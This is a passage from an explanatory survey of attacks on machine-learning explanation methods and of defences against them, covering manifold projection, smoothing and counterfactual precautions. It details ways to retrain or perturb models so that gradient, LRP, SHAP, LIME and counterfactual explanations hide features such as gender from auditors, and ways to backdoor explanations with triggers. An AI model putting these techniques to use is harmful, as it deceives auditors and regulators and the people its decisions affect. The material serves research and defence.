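Every applicant gets the same decision as before. But the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so changing the weights cuts gender's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, from 90% to less than 0.1%. The explanation now makes it look as if the bank considers only money.

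Checking that the scores add up does not reveal the alteration. A common variant of the gradient method multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, and for a linear score it gives the same result as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For a man with an income of 0.5, on a scale where the highest income is 1, and tax of 0.2, the original model gives scores of 0.9 for gender, 0.05 for income and 0 for tax, which sum to 0.95. The altered model gives 0.9, 200.05 and −200, which also sum to 0.95.

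An off-manifold probe would expose the new weights. If an analyst raises this man's income to 0.51 and leaves his tax at 0.2, his score rises by 4 and his odds of approval grow about 55-fold, which is absurd for a credit model. A careful reader might also notice that two huge scores nearly cancel when there are only three features, but this is much harder to see with hundreds. Each additional linear dependence also gives the bank another vector it can add to the weights in any amount.

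The bank has made gender's weight look small beside the others, but that weight is still 0.9 because gender varies independently of income and tax.

### From one credit model to any model

Anders and colleagues prove a general version for curved manifolds and nonlinear models. Suppose the data manifold has $d$ dimensions and the input space has $D$. Take any smooth classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation $h^t$, and scale all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives the same output as $g$ at every point on the manifold, and whose gradient there satisfies

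$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\;\le\;\frac dD .$$

The proof constructs $\tilde g$ near one point of the manifold and then extends it. Choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the manifold and the other $D-d$ lead away from it and equal zero on it. Then define

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x_1,\dots,x_d,0,\dots,0)+\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}h^t_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\,x_i .$$

The sum is zero on the manifold, so the outputs match. The slope in each direction away from the manifold equals the target value. A standard technique from differential geometry blends these local pieces into one smooth function that keeps both properties. The slopes along the manifold are still those of $g$, and each of these $d$ entries contributes at most 1 to the squared error. The other entries contribute nothing, so the average squared error is at most $d/D$.

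The same bound holds for gradient times input and for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through a network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

The theorem's guarantee is stronger when the ratio $d/D$ is smaller. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, Anders and colleagues use about 30 dimensions in their experiments to describe the realistic variations around it, which gives a bound of 0.04. In the credit example $d$ is 2 and $D$ is 3, so the bound is 2/3 and guarantees almost nothing. That attack succeeds because the bank chose an enormous multiplier. The bound is also an average, so a few features can keep their original scores, as gender does.

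### Training the network to draw a "42"

The theorem proves that a suitable model exists without providing a way to find it. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues start from the original network and fine-tune a copy to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i}\big\|g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\big\|^2+\gamma\sum_{i}\big\|h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\big\|^2 .$$

The first term penalises any change in the outputs on the training images. The second penalises any difference between the copy's explanation $h_{\tilde g}$ and the target. The parameter $\gamma$, set to 4, balances the two terms.

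Researchers trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), then fine-tuned them so that their attribution heatmaps would look like a picture of the number 42. After fine-tuning, the heatmap for a shirt or a ship showed a 42, even for test images the network had never seen. The heatmaps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means the pictures are identical. A single manipulated network could produce the 42 under the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods.

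Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. This is consistent with their results on the digit and clothing datasets, where it fell by at most 0.24 percentage points, but on CIFAR10 it fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the explanation method. They don't report how often the two networks predict the same class, but the mean squared difference between their class probabilities never exceeded 0.01. The networks therefore behave similarly but not identically on real inputs, as expected when training only approximates the construction in the proof.

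### Projecting the explanation back onto the data manifold

The proof also suggests a defence. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same slopes along it, so their gradients can differ only in directions that lead off it. Anders and colleagues therefore discard those directions. If $P$ is the projection onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the manifold at $x$, the projected explanation is

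$$\hat h_g(x)=P\,\nabla g(x),\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\nabla g(x)=P\,\nabla\tilde g(x).$$

In the credit example, the tangent directions are $(1,0,0)$, a change of gender, and $(0,1,0.4)$, a rise in income with the matching rise in tax. Projecting the original gradient $(0.9,0.1,0)$ onto these directions gives about $(0.9,0.09,0.03)$. The two large entries of the manipulated gradient $(0.9,400.1,-1000)$ cancel along the second direction, so its projection is exactly the same, and gender again has the largest entry.

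Tax now has a small positive score, although the original model ignored it. On-manifold Shapley values can also give a score to a feature the model ignores. With either method, the bank could dilute gender's score by recording features that duplicate it, such as a form of address.

The defence requires knowing where the manifold lies, and nobody knows this for images. Anders and colleagues estimated it for the digit and clothing images by finding each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitting a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. This failed on CIFAR10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours are different pictures rather than slight variations of it. For CIFAR10, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them, for each class. They then estimated the manifold from the directions in which the reconstruction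 moves when the code changes slightly. This took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets with much larger photographs, such as ImageNet.

With these estimates, the projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike and were less noisy than the unprojected ones. Anders and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the defence by training networks to move the projected explanation towards the 42. On FashionMNIST, the projected explanations moved considerably less than ordinary ones under the ordinary attack, and they remained robust when the researchers raised $\gamma$ from 4 to 9 to make the attack more aggressive.

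Such an attacker can still manipulate explanations to some extent, because the manifold is an estimate and the predictions match only approximately. If both were exact, the attack should in theory have no effect. The theory is weaker still for integrated gradients, since the straight path from the baseline to the input usually leaves the manifold. Anders and colleagues used the projection at the input for the whole path because they found that this worked better.

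Projection also changes the explanations of models that have not been manipulated, probably for the better. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the fraction of an attribution $E$ that lies in the tangent space, $\|PE\|/\|E\|$. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{d/D}$, which is 0.1 for their digit images, where $d = 10$ dimensions and $D = 1{,}024$ pixels. Plain gradients scored higher than that, but lower than integrated gradients and two other refinements on all six datasets. In a user study, participants judged the tangent part of an attribution to be more structured than the rest.

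Bordt and colleagues add that the tangent part is always structured but may not explain anything, since many realistic changes to an image are irrelevant to its class. They also show that a network can generalise well even if its gradients don't align with the manifold. Ordinary training doesn't remove the misalignment that the attack exploits. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, improved the alignment on every dataset.

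In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to the metrics that score explanations. Under this principle, an explanation's score should not change if only the model's off-manifold behaviour changes.

### Useless heatmaps and swapped heatmaps

Anders and colleagues built on experiments with much larger networks. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They minimised the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the explanations. The classification loss keeps the network accurate but does not require it to reproduce its earlier predictions, so the constraint is looser than the one Anders and colleagues used.

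They attacked LRP and Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer to draw a coarse heatmap of the regions that support a class. In what they call passive fooling, the aim is a heatmap that tells the reader nothing useful, and they tried three penalties:

- **Location** pulls the heatmap towards a fixed region, in this case the outer frame of the picture.
- **Top-k** shrinks the scores of the pixels that ranked in the top $k$ percent before the attack.
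- **Centre of mass** pushes the heatmap's centre as far as possible from where it was.

Active fooling retrains a model to show a specific false explanation. The researchers built 1,300 composite pictures containing both African elephants and fire trucks. They trained the model on 1,100 of them so that its heatmap for "elephant" would match the original heatmap for "fire truck", and vice versa.

To measure success, Heo and colleagues compute a loss $t_i$ for each test image and count how often it falls in a chosen interval $R$:

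$$\mathrm{FSR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{t_i\in R\}.$$

The Fooling Success Rate is the share of test images on which the fooling meets a set threshold. For location fooling, the mean squared difference from the target frame must be at most 0.2. For top-k fooling, the remaining score on the formerly important pixels must be at most 0.3. For centre-of-mass fooling, the heatmap's centre of mass must move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For active fooling, the new elephant heatmap's rank correlation with the old fire-truck heatmap must exceed its rank correlation with the old elephant heatmap by at least 0.5.

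Heo and colleagues set these thresholds by eye, comparing heatmaps from successive stages of training with their losses, so the rates for different types of fooling are hard to compare. A heatmap whose centre has moved by a tenth of the diagonal may still lie mostly on the object, whereas a swap that passes the active threshold is clearly false.

The table gives the rates, in percent, when the researchers tested each network with the method they had trained it to fool. They tested passive fooling on 10,000 ImageNet images and active fooling on 200 unseen composites. The two values for active fooling are for the elephant and the fire truck.

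| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Centre of mass, LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Centre of mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Active, LRP | 94.5, 95.0 | 34.0, 31.5 | 0, 0 |
| Active, Grad-CAM | 1.0, 70.0 | 76.0, 87.5 | 4.0, 0 |

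Retraining could usually make a heatmap useless, but it was much less reliable at making the heatmap show a chosen falsehood, and on DenseNet121 it almost completely failed to do so. Heo and colleagues suspect that this is related to the network's complexity. They also think the threshold for success was too strict for DenseNet121, since some of its heatmaps had visibly spread to the wrong object. Such a heatmap is less informative than the original, but it doesn't show the falsehood the attacker chose.

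Retraining a model to fool one explanation method sometimes fooled another. Active fooling of VGG19 through LRP also swapped the Grad-CAM heatmaps in 96.5% of cases, but training against Grad-CAM barely changed the LRP heatmaps. Running several methods therefore gives an auditor some protection, but how much depends on which method the attacker targeted.

After retraining, the network's top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Retraining may therefore have changed which pixels the network relied on, in which case the new heatmap would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 with top-k fooling of Grad-CAM by corrupting pixels in the order given by a heatmap and measuring how fast the prediction deteriorated. Using the original heatmap's order harmed the predictions of the original and retrained networks almost equally, so both relied on much the same pixels.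 Using the new heatmap's order did less harm than a random order, so the new explanation is false, at least for this network.

The change is also hard to undo. Adding random noise to the weights did not greatly reduce the fooling, and it affected the accuracy of an original and a fooled ResNet50 in much the same way. Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training improves the gradients of models that have not been manipulated, but it does not prevent deliberate manipulation. Heo and colleagues manipulated a ResNet50 while continuing to train it adversarially. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, helped more. Retraining VGG19 to produce a convincing false SmoothGrad map lowered its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's first five guesses, by about 10%.

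### Hiding one feature from six methods

A bank or an employer wants something narrower than a false picture: one sensitive feature should look unimportant, whichever method the auditor runs. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, fine-tune a network with the loss

$$\mathcal L'=\mathcal L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x^{(i)}_j}\right| ,$$

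where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary classification loss and $j$ is the sensitive feature. The added term punishes the network whenever a slight change in that feature would alter its loss on one of the $n$ training records. It does not mention any explanation method.

They tested ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, such as race in COMPAS and gender in Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. The sensitive feature dropped in the rankings of all six explanation methods they tried, including integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. Before fine-tuning, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people in the Adult training data, and afterwards it did so for almost nobody. With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

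Accuracy on test data fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on three of the datasets and by 4 to 6 on German Credit. But the old and new networks made different predictions for 7% to 8% of people in a bank marketing dataset, about 10% in Adult and 16% to 19% in the other two. Some of the difference in the explanations may therefore reflect a real difference between the models.

It is hard to tell how much the attack actually reduces a network's dependence on the sensitive feature. The penalty applies only to slopes at the training points, and a yes/no feature takes only two values. Suppose gender $x$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, and the output is $3x^2-2x^3$. The slope, $6x-6x^2$, is zero at both values, so a gradient explanation would show no dependence on gender, even though every woman gets 0 and every man gets 1. Dimanov and colleagues think their attack mostly flattens the function in this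 way. As evidence, they show that the fine-tuned networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant.

But flattening alone should not make integrated gradients understate gender's importance. In this example, the method gives gender a full score of 1 for a man when the baseline is a woman. Since integrated gradients and SHAP also ranked gender near the bottom, the networks had probably reduced their direct use of it to some extent. They could have used substitutes for gender. Dimanov and colleagues note that a marital status of "husband" or "wife" reveals a person's gender.

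Dimanov and colleagues also measured unfairness directly, by comparing groups' approval rates, their approval rates among deserving applicants, and the model's accuracy for each group. Fine-tuning lowered the attribution of the sensitive feature in every model, but it made some models fairer and others less fair. A low attribution is weak evidence of fairness even when it is truthful. Dimanov and colleagues construct a model that ignores gender, yet approves both deserving men in a tiny dataset and rejects the only deserving woman.

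### Counterfactuals that become cheap after a small change

Auditors can use counterfactual explanations to compare how much refused applicants from different groups would have to change to be approved. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) train models that pass this comparison but still let members of one group be approved with much smaller changes. In their illustration, men and women who were refused a loan are told to make changes of similar size. But if someone changes a man's age by half a year before running the search for a counterfactual, the search finds a far smaller change that would get him the loan.

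Most software starts its search at the applicant's own record and takes small steps until none improves its objective. If the objective has several valleys, the starting point determines where the search ends. The attack exploits this by training the model so that searches from real records end in a distant valley, while a search from a record shifted by a small fixed vector $\delta$ ends in a close one.

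Training has two stages. In the first, the attacker learns $\delta$ and the model together, aiming for accurate classification, a small $\delta$, and approval of refused members of the favoured group once $\delta$ is added to their records. In the second, the attacker keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to stay accurate, to make the counterfactuals for the two groups require equally large changes on average, and to make those for the favoured group require only small changes once $\delta$ is added.

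The second stage requires knowing how the result of a search changes when the model's parameters $\theta$ change, and differentiating through every step of the search would be impractical. Slack and colleagues use the fact that the search stops where its objective $G$ is flat. If $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the counterfactual it found, then

$$\frac{\partial x_{\mathrm{cf}}}{\partial\theta}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x_{\mathrm{cf}}^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_{\mathrm{cf}}} .$$

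The formula needs only the end point, so it works for any search of this type.

Four methods of searching for counterfactuals were tested on the Communities and Crime dataset, where a prediction of low crime is the favourable outcome and majority-black communities are the protected group. Each counterfactual was scored by its distance from the original record.

| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after shift | Reduction |
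|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE, which returns several options | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

On German Credit, the reductions were between 1.8 and 2.2 times, perhaps because the search could change only 7 features there, compared with 99 in the crime data. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points and barely changed for several models. Concealment was generally good, but a noticeable gap between the two groups of communities remained with DiCE.

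The close counterfactuals found after the shift also exist for the original record. If the model approves a slightly shifted version of an applicant's record, that version is itself a close counterfactual for the original, and the search has missed it. The software then returns a weak counterfactual, which a reader will take for the nearest one. A search guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual would find the close one for every applicant who has one, so Slack and colleagues call for methods with such guarantees.

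In the meantime they suggest three precautions, which they tested on the crime data with the search by Wachter and colleagues. The first is to start the search from a randomly perturbed copy of the record. This cut the reduction to 1.2 times, even for a model trained to defeat that kind of start, and that model's accuracy was only 75%. Starting from the average approved record instead barely helped, leaving a reduction of 16.9 times. The second is to let the search change fewer features, which also weakened the attack and had little effect on accuracy. The third is to use a smaller model. A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

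The attacker has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests. They leave open whether a model trained against one method would also produce false explanations under another.

### Retraining against LIME, and attacks with ordinary training

Most of these attacks work through gradients, but retraining can also defeat methods that only query the model. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents Makrut, an attack on LIME that needs no wrapper. It exploits the difference between hard labels, the classes a model predicts, and soft labels, the probabilities behind them. A model can keep predicting "approve" while its probability of approval moves between 0.6 and 0.9, and LIME's linear fit to the probabilities will pick up that movement. Hegde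 and colleagues used this to make all of a model's explanations uninformative and to hide the decisive features of an unfair model. They also made a chosen explanation appear whenever the input contains a hidden trigger.

Retraining a model to show false explanations reportedly works even if users can verify that the answers come from the right model. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic protocol by which a provider can prove, without revealing the model, that it computed a LIME-style explanation correctly and from the same model that it uses for everyone. The protocol rules out swapping models or tampering with the calculation, but it can't rule out a model trained to give innocuous explanations, because the correct calculation then yields the false explanation. *ExpProof* suggests a further cryptographic proof covering the training itself.

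Such a proof could reveal an extra term in the training loss, but some manipulation doesn't need one. *X Hacking* (2024) describes an analyst who trains many models, making individually defensible choices about the type of model, its architecture and the treatment of missing data. The analyst then keeps one that predicts well and has convenient SHAP values, for example with the awkward feature outside the top $k$. Other attacks leave the weights alone and rearrange the outputs. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes small random changes to a model's rankings that leave protected features with almost no SHAP attribution. In both cases, a perfect record of how the provider trained the final model would show nothing unusual. An auditor would also need to know which other models the provider trained and discarded, and what happens to the outputs after the model computes them.

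## How can an explanation be changed for chosen inputs?

Retraining a model so that its explanations are false usually affects every input, so anyone who collects enough explanations may notice a pattern. An attacker attracts less attention by falsifying the explanations of only a few selected inputs. The simplest way is to alter those inputs slightly, which requires no control over the model. An attacker who controls the training can instead install a trigger, a small pattern that makes the explanation false whenever it appears in an input.

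### Small changes with large effects

If a model outputs the larger of two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, its gradient is $(1,0)$ at $(0.51,0.50)$ and $(0,1)$ at $(0.50,0.51)$. Each feature changes by only 0.01 and the output is 0.51 at both points, but the attribution moves entirely from the first feature to the second.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes of this kind in photographs. Let $I(x)$ be the attribution for image $x$, scaled so that the scores sum to 1, and let $\delta$ be the change to the image. The attacker solves

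$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and an unchanged predicted class.}$$

$D$ measures how much the attribution has changed, and $\epsilon$ caps the change in any single pixel value. Ghorbani and colleagues used three versions of $D$. The first increases as the total score of the originally top-ranked pixels falls, the second as the heatmap's centre of mass moves, and the third as the total score rises inside a region the attacker chooses. The software takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases $D$, and trims any pixel change that exceeds the cap. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept their predicted class.

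In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. The attacker therefore replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the search. The resulting images also change the original network's explanations.

On 512 ImageNet photographs and the SqueezeNet network, the first two versions worked far better than random noise of the same size, and the network's confidence hardly changed. However, a list of top pixels is unstable even without an attacker. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, left less than 30% overlap between the old and new lists of the 1,000 most important pixels. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares the input with a reference.

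The deliberate attacks substantially changed the overall shape of the heatmaps, while random noise did not. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass between two heatmaps agreed best with how different they looked to people. In one attack that targeted a chosen region, the heatmap for an image of a trailer truck moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

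They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. After a single-step attack with a cap of 8 on a network that tells roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case, the most influential images for a sunflower image changed from other sunflowers to pink and red roses, while the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

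Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the attribution methods worked correctly. In the two-feature example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are the true gradients at their respective points. The second explanation is faithful in that narrow sense but misleading, because a reader will expect the first feature not to matter for almost identical inputs.

### Why curvature matters

To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has $H=0$, so its gradient can't move at all. For a model with one nonlinear unit, $S(x)=q(w\cdot x)$, Ghorbani and colleagues work out the relative change in each score as

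$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)} .$$

The attacker maximises $w\cdot\delta$ by moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and $d$ entries of equal magnitude, this is $\epsilon\sqrt d$, or $10\epsilon$ for 100 inputs and about $388\epsilon$ for the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. This fits their finding that the small CIFAR10 images resisted attack better than the ImageNet ones.

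But under the formula, every score changes by the same proportion, so the ranking of features stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several units with different weights, as in the model that outputs the larger feature. In deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction, so an attacker can change one without changing the other.

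Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went beyond disrupting an explanation and made it match a picture of their choice. They minimised

$$\mathcal L=\big\|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-h^t\big\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-g(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target, $g$ the network's output and $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the altered image. Anders and colleagues used the same two penalties for retraining, but here the network's weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the pixels.

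Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method on the VGG-16 network. They altered each photograph to make its heatmap match that of another, randomly chosen photograph. After a few thousand steps, the heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs looked very similar to the originals. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. The attack worked about as well on three other networks, including DenseNet-121, which Heo and colleagues had mostly failed to retrain to produce a chosen false explanation.

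Their account of why this works is geometric. Imagine walking along a contour line on a hillside. The height stays the same, but the uphill direction turns as the contour bends. Inputs with the same output form a surface of this kind, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs on the same surface. For a network with softplus units, under mild conditions,

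$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)\ \le\ \beta\,C\;d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. On a strongly folded surface, this path can be long even if the two images are almost identical. The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus units bend:

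$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

For large $\beta$, this function is nearly ReLU, with a sharp corner at zero. For small $\beta$, the corner becomes a gentle curve. The bound limits how far an attack can move an explanation, but an attack may move it much less.

### Smoothing the explanation

Because the bound shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing explanations from a copy of the network that uses softplus units with $\beta$ around 1. The original network still makes the predictions. The two-feature model can be written as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Smoothed with $\beta=1$, it has a gradient of about $(0.5025,0.4975)$ at the first point and $(0.4975,0.5025)$ at the second. The explanation barely changes between the two points, and it now gives the nearly tied features nearly equal credit.

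Smoothing also changes explanations that were already accurate. At $(0.9,0.1)$, the original gradient is $(1,0)$, which correctly reflects that the second feature has no effect unless it rises by more than 0.8. The smoothed gradient is about $(0.69,0.31)$, because it describes a smoother function than the one used to make decisions.

In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original heatmaps for all six methods. An attacker who knew about the defence could target the smoothed explanations directly, but these were substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad gave similar protection. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network and a suitable noise distribution, SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing agree in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically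 needs 10 to 50.

### An attack in one step

These searches need the network's derivatives and hundreds or thousands of steps. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attacker who sees only a model's predictions and explanations and alters the image once.

1. The attacker queries the model on the original image and notes the second most likely class, for instance "cat" for a picture of a dog.
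2. From a stock of cat pictures, they take the one that the model classifies most confidently and request its explanation.
3. They select the colour values with the highest positive scores in that explanation, a share $k$ of the total, and blend them into the dog picture with weight $\alpha$. Each selected value $x$ becomes $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the value at the same place in the cat picture.

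Pesce and colleagues measured success as the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores, divided by the total absolute score before the attack. They compared the attack with Gaussian noise on ImageNet pictures, using ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the results for $\alpha=0.06$ and $k=10\%$. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs to approximate Shapley values.

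| Network and explanation method | Change in explanation: attack | Change in explanation: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61% | 52% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 75% | 41% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% | 56% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

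On ResNet-18, the attack changed the explanations only slightly more than noise did. With DeepLIFT SHAP, noise changed them more than the attack did when $k$ was 1% or 5%. On ViT-B16, the attack had roughly twice the effect of noise.

Pesce and colleagues estimated how visible the changes were using structural similarity, an automatic comparison of brightness, contrast and local structure. The attacked pictures were highly similar to the originals, but the noisy ones were even more so, which means the attack in the table is somewhat more visible than the noise it is compared with. They deliberately tried blending weights up to 0.15, at which the change can be quite visible.

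The measure of success also doesn't distinguish a different explanation from a rescaled one. Doubling every score would count as a 100% change, although the heatmap would show the same pattern. The results show that an attack that needs little computation can disturb a transformer's scores, but not that a reader would draw a different conclusion from them. The attacker also can't control what the new explanation shows.

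### Attacks that people might hear

Researchers have applied the same idea to text classifiers and, more recently, to sound. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated music, using 100 recordings. The explanations were Grad-CAM and LRP heatmaps over time and frequency, which show the parts of a recording that led to a detector's classification.

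A cap on the size of the change is a poor guide to whether people will hear it, because loud sounds can mask quieter ones. The attack therefore minimises

$$\mathcal L(\delta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{explain}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{aud}}\,\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\;20\log_{10}|\mathcal F(\delta)|-T(x)\big)^2\Big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{pred}}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pred}} .$$

The first term is the similarity between the old and new heatmaps. In the second, $\mathcal F(\delta)$ is the added sound split into frequencies, and $T(x)$ is the level below which the recording should mask that sound, according to a model of human hearing. Only sound above that level is penalised. The last term penalises a change in the classifier's prediction.

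Kitłowski and colleagues compared this attack with projected gradient descent, which limits only the size of the change, and X-Shift, which pushes the heatmap towards an irrelevant region. They estimated sound quality with six automatic measures. The table gives the median for two of them, PESQ (up to 4.5) and PEAQ (from −4 to 0), where higher is better.

| Detector | Masking attack: PESQ, PEAQ | Gradient descent: PESQ, PEAQ | X-Shift: PESQ, PEAQ |
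|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 4.06, −2.00 | 2.77, −3.39 | 3.87, −1.80 |
| SpecTTTra | 3.77, −2.55 | 2.76, −3.39 | 3.74, −2.10 |
| VGGish | 4.43, −0.41 | 2.84, −3.37 | 3.78, −2.16 |

On the PEAQ scale, 0 means that listeners can't hear a difference, and −2 means that they find it slightly annoying. By this measure, the masking attack was nearly inaudible only against VGGish. The attack scored better on PESQ, and the study didn't include a listening test to resolve the disagreement.

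To combine the size of the manipulation with its audibility, Kitłowski and colleagues propose an Audio Fragility Score. For each recording it is

$$\Big(1-\frac{C+T}{2}\Big)\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{same verdict}]\cdot Q ,$$

where $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two heatmaps, $T$ is the overlap between their top-ranked entries (not the masking level), and $Q$ is the sound quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the heatmap changed completely, the verdict stayed the same and the sound hardly suffered.

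They ranked the nine combinations of detector and attack by this score, with lower ranks meaning greater vulnerability. AST had a mean rank of 3.0, VGGish 4.2 and SpecTTTra 7.8. The ranks don't measure how far the heatmaps moved, and since the score includes sound quality, SpecTTTra's good result may be partly due to the poorer sound of the altered recordings. AST and SpecTTTra are both transformers, but their ranks differ widely, so the vulnerability of ViT-B16 to the one-step attack doesn't extend to transformers in general.

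Dense rock and electronic tracks were the easiest to attack, probably because they mask more added sound. Classical and acoustic recordings with frequent silences were the hardest.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker who perturbs inputs has to prepare each one separately. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, moved the work into training, so that afterwards anyone can falsify an explanation by adding the trigger to an input. They fine-tuned an image classifier on ordinary pictures and on copies with the trigger, minimising

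$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\;\mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\big).$$

$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\mathrm{dsim}$ measures how far the explanation $h(x;\theta)$ is from a target explanation $r_x$, which is the original model's explanation for an ordinary picture and an explanation the attacker chooses for a picture with the trigger.

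The classifier was a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, and the basic trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. In the simplest attack, the trigger changed only the explanation. In other versions, it also changed the prediction to "automobile" and produced one of four explanations: a fixed square, a fixed random pattern, the inverse of the true heatmap, or the heatmap the image would have had without the trigger. The last hides the attack most completely, because an ordinary heatmap would usually highlight the trigger.

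The table shows the structural dissimilarity between the explanations of triggered pictures and the attacker's target. It is 0 for identical heatmaps and 0.5 for heatmaps with no structural resemblance. The propagation method is related to LRP.

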